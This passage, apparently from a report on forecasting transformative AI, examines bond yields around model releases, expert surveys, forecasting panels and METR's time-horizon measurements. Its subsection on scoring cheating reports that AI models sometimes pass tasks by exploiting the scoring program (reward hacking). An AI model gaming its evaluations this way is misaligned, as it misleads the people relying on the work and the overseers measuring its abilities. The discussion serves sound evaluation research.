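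Another objection is that the effect of expected growth on interest rates depends on what the growth consists of. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people who expect to own more of the same goods have little reason to save for them. If they expect new kinds of goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they may want to save more today, which would push rates down.

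### Bond yields around AI releases

A more direct test examines how bond prices respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds around the release of major models. A version revised in July 2026 uses 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before the release, when some outsiders already had access to the models.

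To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year. They measured changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and also used a 30-day version of this window. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, random dates produced a movement this large about 4 per cent of the time in the shorter window and 13 per cent in the longer one. A different method, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8 and 15 per cent. The evidence for a response to releases in general is therefore moderate and depends on the window.

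The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to be good news about progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the release dates by whether the median forecast for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and random dates matched that fall less than 1 per cent of the time in the shorter window. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13, although they would have risen if they simply followed AI news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news, because on average forecasters slightly raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040.

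There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the declines. The 30 releases came in just over three years, so the windows overlap heavily, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. The share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI companies, showed no consistent response. It would be odd if releases changed beliefs about the whole economy's future but not about the company that profits most directly from AI.

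If the declines are real, r = ρ + θg implies that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or less risk of an extreme outcome. With θ at 2, the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it would have cut the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Those two outcomes have the same effect in the formula because money loses its value in both. Andrews and Farboodi had estimated the cut in probability at 0.208 points in a September 2025 version that covered half as many releases. Even at 0.098 points per release, the total over 30 releases is almost three percentage points, which they consider surprisingly large.

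Other economists have proposed ways for yields to fall while expected growth rises. In Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by assuming that AI enriches households that save most of any extra wealth.

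Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors may see good news about AI as good news for the government's finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so government bonds would become safer and yields would fall. But Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the price of insurance against a US default. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

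If any of these explanations for falling yields is right, low interest rates are compatible with investors expecting explosive growth, and the argument by Chow and colleagues is much weaker. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. Asking people directly what they expect avoids inferring their beliefs from prices.

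## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, which reconstructed Kurzweil's argument, has run the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. Other organisations question a standing panel at regular intervals or let anyone submit a forecast. News reports often reduce the results to a single year, which depends on how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers as well as on what respondents believe.

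### From individual answers to a single year

AI Impacts asks survey respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how the answers become a date. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the event is 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The other half say how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

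Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every other year as well. If Fᵢ(y) is the probability on person i's curve that the event happens by year y, and n people answered, the combined curve is

F(y) = (F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) / n

The headline date is the year by which respondents, on average, give the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. It can differ from the year that a typical respondent would choose. Suppose three researchers put the chance of the event by 2050 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so 2050 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think the event probably won't have happened by then.

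Extreme answers can make the mean forecast absurd. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated how many years it would take before machines had an even chance of being able to do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

The fitted curves also distort some answers. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable constants and so cannot usually pass through three points. One respondent gave the event a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed.

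### Who answered, and how the date moved

For the first survey, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023.

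The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

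The table gives the year in which the combined probability reached 50 per cent. The last column comes from a separate question about automating every occupation.

| Survey | All tasks | Years ahead | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks moved only slightly earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. The date for all tasks then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and the next one probably explains much of that change.

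Some of the movement since 2016 could come from a change in who answered, since the first survey covered two conferences and the latest covered six venues. About nine in ten people invited to the latest survey did not reply, which would bias the result only if their views differed from those of the people who did. Leading AI companies also publish less at these venues now, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as the organisers acknowledge.

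*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than the others and were more certain about it. People who work towards human-level AI may know more about it, but they may also have chosen the work because they already thought success was near.

### Tasks and occupations

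Respondents put full automation of tasks in 2042 and full automation of occupations in 2098, the last two dates in the table. This 56-year gap is hard to defend logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks.

The two questions also differ in that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future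 of AI* (2024), the article on the 2023 survey, reports a gap of about 70 years between the dates for tasks and occupations, with 774 people answering about occupations.

Changing only the format of the answers also moved the even-odds date by about two decades in 2023, when two groups answered the same question about tasks. Respondents asked for a number of years typically gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance in 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave 30 per cent for 20 years and reached 50 per cent only for 40 years.

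Adamczewski argues that analysts should combine the answers about tasks and occupations, because people remember only one headline figure, usually the earlier one. Among 20 papers citing the 2023 survey, he found six that gave only the date for tasks, one that gave both dates, and 13 that gave neither.

| Question and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
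| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling the questions prevents selective quotation, but 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers and may not be a date anyone believes. The answers also vary widely, with the middle half of the pooled respondents giving probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent for 2048. Some of this variation comes from the different questions, and Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

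The medians are therefore poor estimates of when machines will be able to do everything. They are more useful for tracking changes in opinion, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical from one survey to the next. Researchers have come to expect faster progress since 2022, with the median date moving earlier by about 18 years for tasks and 66 for occupations.

A threshold of "all" tasks would be a problem even if respondents' answers were consistent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecasts were 25 years for 90 per cent and 50 years for 99 per cent. By these forecasts, the share left to people falls about eightfold in the first 25 years, from 78.5 per cent to 10, and tenfold in the next 25, to 1 per cent. If it kept falling tenfold every 25 years, AI would reach 99.9 per cent after another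 25 years but would never reach 100 per cent.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI:

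- A commercially available system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The first condition is demanding because it covers every occupation. If there were 100 occupations and AI had an independent 99 per cent chance of mastering each by some date, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of mastering them all. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one advance would help with many occupations, but the last occupation AI mastered would still determine the date.

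No test can settle whether a system meets this definition, so the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80 per cent. Assuming that this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, with the experts putting a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

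These conditional dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 includes it:

| Year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions. The dates also refer to when a majority of the panel would agree that a system has met the definition, which could be well after one first does.

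Questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misreport. One such error was discussed alongside *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel. The institute had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI was following a rapid scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, wording the institute later corrected. An expert could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose that description and still think the description wrong. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority will hold a particular view.

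Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 per cent said it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The poll was small and reached different people from the institute's panel, so the definition may not account for the whole difference. It probably accounts for some of it, because few people could think that AI already outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

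The institute's panellists think AI could change the world without meeting the strict definition. They also rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would rank with agriculture, at level 9, and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, at level 10. The combined chance is 35 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for agreement on AGI by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. But if the singularity means a transformation of that size, the AGI date may be a poor guide to when it will happen.

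### Metaculus and dates that drift

Metaculus, the website whose medians Andrews and Farboodi used to classify AI releases, lets anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time. One of its questions concerns "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. This threshold is far lower than the institute's. The median date moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even though AI systems kept improving.

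A forecast date can move later even when nothing suggests that progress has slowed. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in each coming year if it has not happened already, so the median is 3.1 years away. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still 3.1 years away, and the date has moved a year later. Strict question wording can delay the date further, because even if a system could pass all the required tests, the question stays open until somebody runs them.

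The same drift makes the changes in the AI Impacts series more informative. Respondents who had learned nothing new between surveys should have given the same date or a slightly later one. Instead, the date for all tasks moved at least 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Changes that large need another explanation, such as surprising progress or a different mix of respondents.

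### How well people have predicted AI before

Before the large surveys, most dated forecasts of AI came from individuals. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Predictions often differed by 50 years, and experts' predictions looked much like those of journalists and other non-experts.

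Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about such forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. The second belief, that AI is always about 20 years away, had more support, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones falling 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

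The predictions contradict one another so widely that they cannot all be accurate, which is good evidence that experts as a group had little special insight. They are weaker evidence that the predicted dates were always too early, because by 2012 only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed. People who expected AI in 2060 could not yet have been proved wrong. The analysis also covers individuals who mostly named a date, while modern surveys collect probabilities from hundreds of people.

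The recent medians still fall in the suspicious range. AI Impacts' dates for all tasks were 24 years ahead in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and the institute's medians of 2050 and 2047 were 24 and 21 years ahead in 2026. If respondents were only following the old habit, each new survey should again give a date about 20 years away. The AI Impacts series has not followed that pattern so far. It began at 45 years, and the time remaining has since shrunk by more than a year per calendar year. A new survey with a date less than 16 years ahead would be further evidence against the habit as an explanation.

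Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research to explain why the record was so poor. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI faces one event that has never happened and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts, making predictions that can be checked sooner, and using explicit models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that keeps revising its medians, uses such models.

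### What short-range forecasts can show

The institute's panel follows the second suggestion by also asking about the near future. For one question, participants forecast the longest software task that the best AI model could complete with an 80 per cent success rate, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

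On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts'. Within 18 days, the measured length had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by the end of December.

The experts' longer forecast also fits poorly with their shorter one. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling time of well over two years after 2026. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' two medians may come from different people, so no individual expert was necessarily inconsistent. As a group, though, the experts expected a sharp slowdown that had not yet appeared in the measurements.

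A single short-range error like this is not enough to determine how far the AGI date should move. Suppose AI completes eight-hour tasks in 2028 instead of 2030, taking two years from 2026 rather than four. If AI is simply two years ahead of schedule, the experts' AGI date moves from 2050 to 2048. If progress is twice as fast as they expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to 12, and the date becomes 2038. Kurzweil's predictions that came true late raise the same question, because the delay could be a fixed lag or a sign of slower progress.

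Forecasters who predicted the benchmark correctly would not necessarily predict the date of AGI more accurately. Two forecasters might both expect 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but one expects AGI in 2035 because she thinks the same methods will work in every occupation, while the other expects it in 2080 because he thinks most jobs need abilities that nobody yet knows how to build. The 2026 result is equally probable on both views, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A question about jobs that current systems do badly would distinguish the two views much better.

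Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through steady work from progress through new ideas. Steady work is fairly predictable because many engineers' efforts average out, but new ideas are not, which is why mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Over a few months, benchmark scores may rise mainly through steady work. A forecaster can learn how fast they rise and still know little about whether AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made.

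Rapid progress in one field does not settle this disagreement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 statement that its Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the code it merged. A panellist could treat this as a sign that other office work will soon follow, or as a success in an occupation where computers can check much of the output automatically. Under the institute's definition, AI must also succeed where such checks are difficult. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting when machines will overtake people in every occupation.

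## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of tasks AI can complete, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025 and calls a time horizon. METR usually reports time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate, while the panel's question used 80 per cent. Kurzweil extrapolated computing power and had to guess how long the software would take to develop. Time horizons measure what the software can do, and they have grown steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend to tasks that take people months or years.

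### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. People with relevant expertise attempt them, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts, or estimates the time if there are none. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and that models complete nearly all of the shortest tasks.

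For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can take this form:

odds of success = (h/t)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are 1, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4, so the 80 per cent horizon is h/4^(1/b). The curve relates success to task length at one moment, so it does not imply that horizons follow an S-curve over time.

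The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. These values imply that b is about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The model's success rate rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent when the task is half as long, and to 69 per cent when it is a quarter as long.

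### The series from 2023 to 2026

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table combines some of these estimates with later ones. The figures for o1, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

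| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | |
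| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours | |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in a little over three years. The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate its 50 per cent point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated.

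METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, with a reported doubling time of about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

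The doubling time depends heavily on the year in which the fit begins. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. Greenblatt (2025) had noticed the same pattern in the older data in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, with 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Either progress sped up around 2024 or a few strong models made it look that way. Switching from the old task set to the new one made less difference, shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 and leaving the long-run figure unchanged.

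### From 16 hours to a working year

Two common thresholds for turning this trend into a date are a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 for a month, and log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0 for a year

The dates below count from 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | 50% success on month-long tasks | 50% success on year-long tasks |
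|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 110 days | November 2026 update | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | March 2028 | February 2030 |

The shortest wait is 301 days and the longest is 1,365, which is 4.5 times as long. Starting the fit in 2019 instead of 2024 multiplies the wait by 2.2, and raising the threshold from a month to a year multiplies it by 2.1. The fitting window and the threshold therefore contribute about equally to the spread.

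A more recent starting value hardly changes the result. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of such extrapolations that the technology writer Naam published on the day of METR's update, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal capabilities index to infer that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, apparently at 50 per cent success. If the horizon starts at 35 hours on 20 November and doubles every 110 days, it reaches a month in July 2027 and a year in August 2028, both about two months later than in the table.

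Requiring 80 per cent success delays the dates further. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings short of 16 hours. If the 80 per cent horizon also doubles every 110 days, it reaches a month in January 2028 and a year in February 2029.

None of these dates is a forecast of the singularity, because nobody knows what task length, if any, would amount to full automation of AI research. The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, since a spreadsheet can do arithmetic that would take a person a year but cannot do research. Research also involves choosing which tasks to attempt, dropping those that are not working and noticing when a result is wrong. A system with an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each of twelve month-long tasks would complete all twelve about once in 4,000 attempts. Real projects allow retries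 and corrections, so the true success rate could be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from the horizon alone.

AI could also speed up research long before it reaches any of these thresholds, which might shorten the doubling time, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume. METR tries to measure this speedup in a separate study of Anthropic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, notes that a horizon has a precise meaning only relative to the tasks used to measure it. A threshold of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks may therefore differ from 2,000 hours of laboratory work.

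### Few long tasks, and uncertain human times

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the latest models, but METR has the least information about them. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five. The times for the rest are estimates. If those estimates were twice the true values, the measured horizons of the strongest models would be up to twice as long as they should be, while GPT-4's would be unaffected. Correcting the error would reduce the rise from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview from eight doublings to seven and make the average doubling time about 14 per cent longer.

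*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in human task times affects the results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some tasks have only a few attempts and people failed others altogether. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 per cent, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

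An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 110 days per doubling it would move the threshold dates by a little over four months, which is small compared with the effect of the choice of fitting window. It would be more serious if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. Those people would finish sooner than an average expert, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short and the trend would look slower than it is.

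Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own staff's peers. A larger and more representative sample would improve the horizon estimates, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest it would change the estimated growth rate much less, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

### How to score cheating

AI models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR has removed or rewritten some tasks that made this easy, but it still has to decide how to count any remaining cases.

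Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of tasks of a certain length, and a third of those passes involve cheating. The success rate is 60 per cent if METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, 40 per cent if it counts them as failures, and 50 per cent if it excludes them. On a curve like that of Opus 4.5, the gap between 60 and 40 per cent corresponds to a fourfold difference in the horizon, which is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the latest rate. More capable models may find more ways to exploit a scoring program, so counting cheating as success could also exaggerate the growth rate.

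None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. For a customer who needs the work done, though, the model has failed. The best check is to calculate the horizon under each rule and see whether the trend still appears.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original technical paper, also gave models credit for partial results, which nearly doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to almost two hours. According to the paper, this method overstates the horizons of recent models because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance half the time.

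### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus argues that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR partly answers this with its chart for 80 per cent success, which rises at a similar rate from a much lower level. Marcus would also like figures for 95 and 99 per cent.

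METR's formula can be used to make rough estimates of time horizons at higher success rates. The ratio between Mythos Preview's 50 and 80 per cent horizons implies a b of about 0.85. If the same curve holds for short tasks, the model has a 95 per cent horizon of about half an hour and a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives two minutes at 95 per cent and seven seconds at 99 per cent. These estimates extend a curve well beyond the points used to draw it, and METR measured the two models with different sets of tasks.

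Even so, Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon is little help to an employer deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised with a day's work. His argument is weaker if he means that reliability has not improved. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 80 per cent horizon rose almost sevenfold, from 27 minutes to 186, while the 50 per cent horizon rose roughly threefold. How much reliability matters depends on how hard the work is to check. A 50 per cent success rate is useful if a program can test each result and discard the failures, but much less useful if an expert has to spend hours finding the mistakes.

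### Tasks that a computer can score

Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. Witkin quotes METR's list of how the tasks differ from real work: they do not involve other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. METR accepts these differences, so the dispute is over how much they matter.

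They may affect the growth rate as well as the level. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures concentrated in those two fields. A fourth measure, on which models could not use outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule it out. The fast trend since 2024 may therefore describe the kinds of work easiest to train for.

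METR's November update begins to test this directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America quotes no doubling time for such tasks, and one cannot be calculated from a rate of zero useful designs. That rate could remain at zero for years or rise quickly once a few designs succeed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

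### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Company records provide another check because they cover work that researchers actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. The success rate rose substantially between March and October 2026. It also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

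Naam used these records to estimate an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave about nine minutes. He compared these estimates with horizons predicted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubles with each gain of about five ECI points. The predicted horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates.

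Part of this gap exists because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's times are for a generally skilled person who is new to the problem, while a company's researchers know their own code and methods. Naam notes that METR thought such specialists might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten reduces them to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, equivalent to six or seven months of progress at the latest rate, compared with about a year and a half without the correction.

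Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The calculation below uses METR's formula to roughly estimate horizons from OpenAI's published success rates, taking 2.8 hours as the typical length of a two-to-four-hour task and 5.7 hours for a four-to-eight-hour task.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
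|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, which means it doubled about every five months. This is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run trend. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their reliability on short ones did not improve to a similar degree. Whether progress at OpenAI looks fast or slow therefore depends on which success rate the forecaster chooses.

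The 80 per cent figures are sensitive to small changes in the data used here, because they lie far below its two-hour minimum. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 14 per cent instead of 13, the 80 per cent horizon for that month would have been 9 minutes, and the later rise would look much larger. Naam also had the success rates for shorter tasks, so his finding of slow growth is better supported than this calculation. But some failures on short tasks may be due to unclear instructions or other causes unrelated to length. If one task in ten were impossible for such reasons, a model would have to complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam adjusted for this, though the size of the correction is uncertain.

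Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down even as they contributed more. The company records are closer than METR's tasks to the work that matters for an intelligence explosion, but METR can measure growth more cleanly because it gives every model the same tasks.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on work its employees do regularly, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standards a colleague's work would have to meet. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest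 ECI scores.

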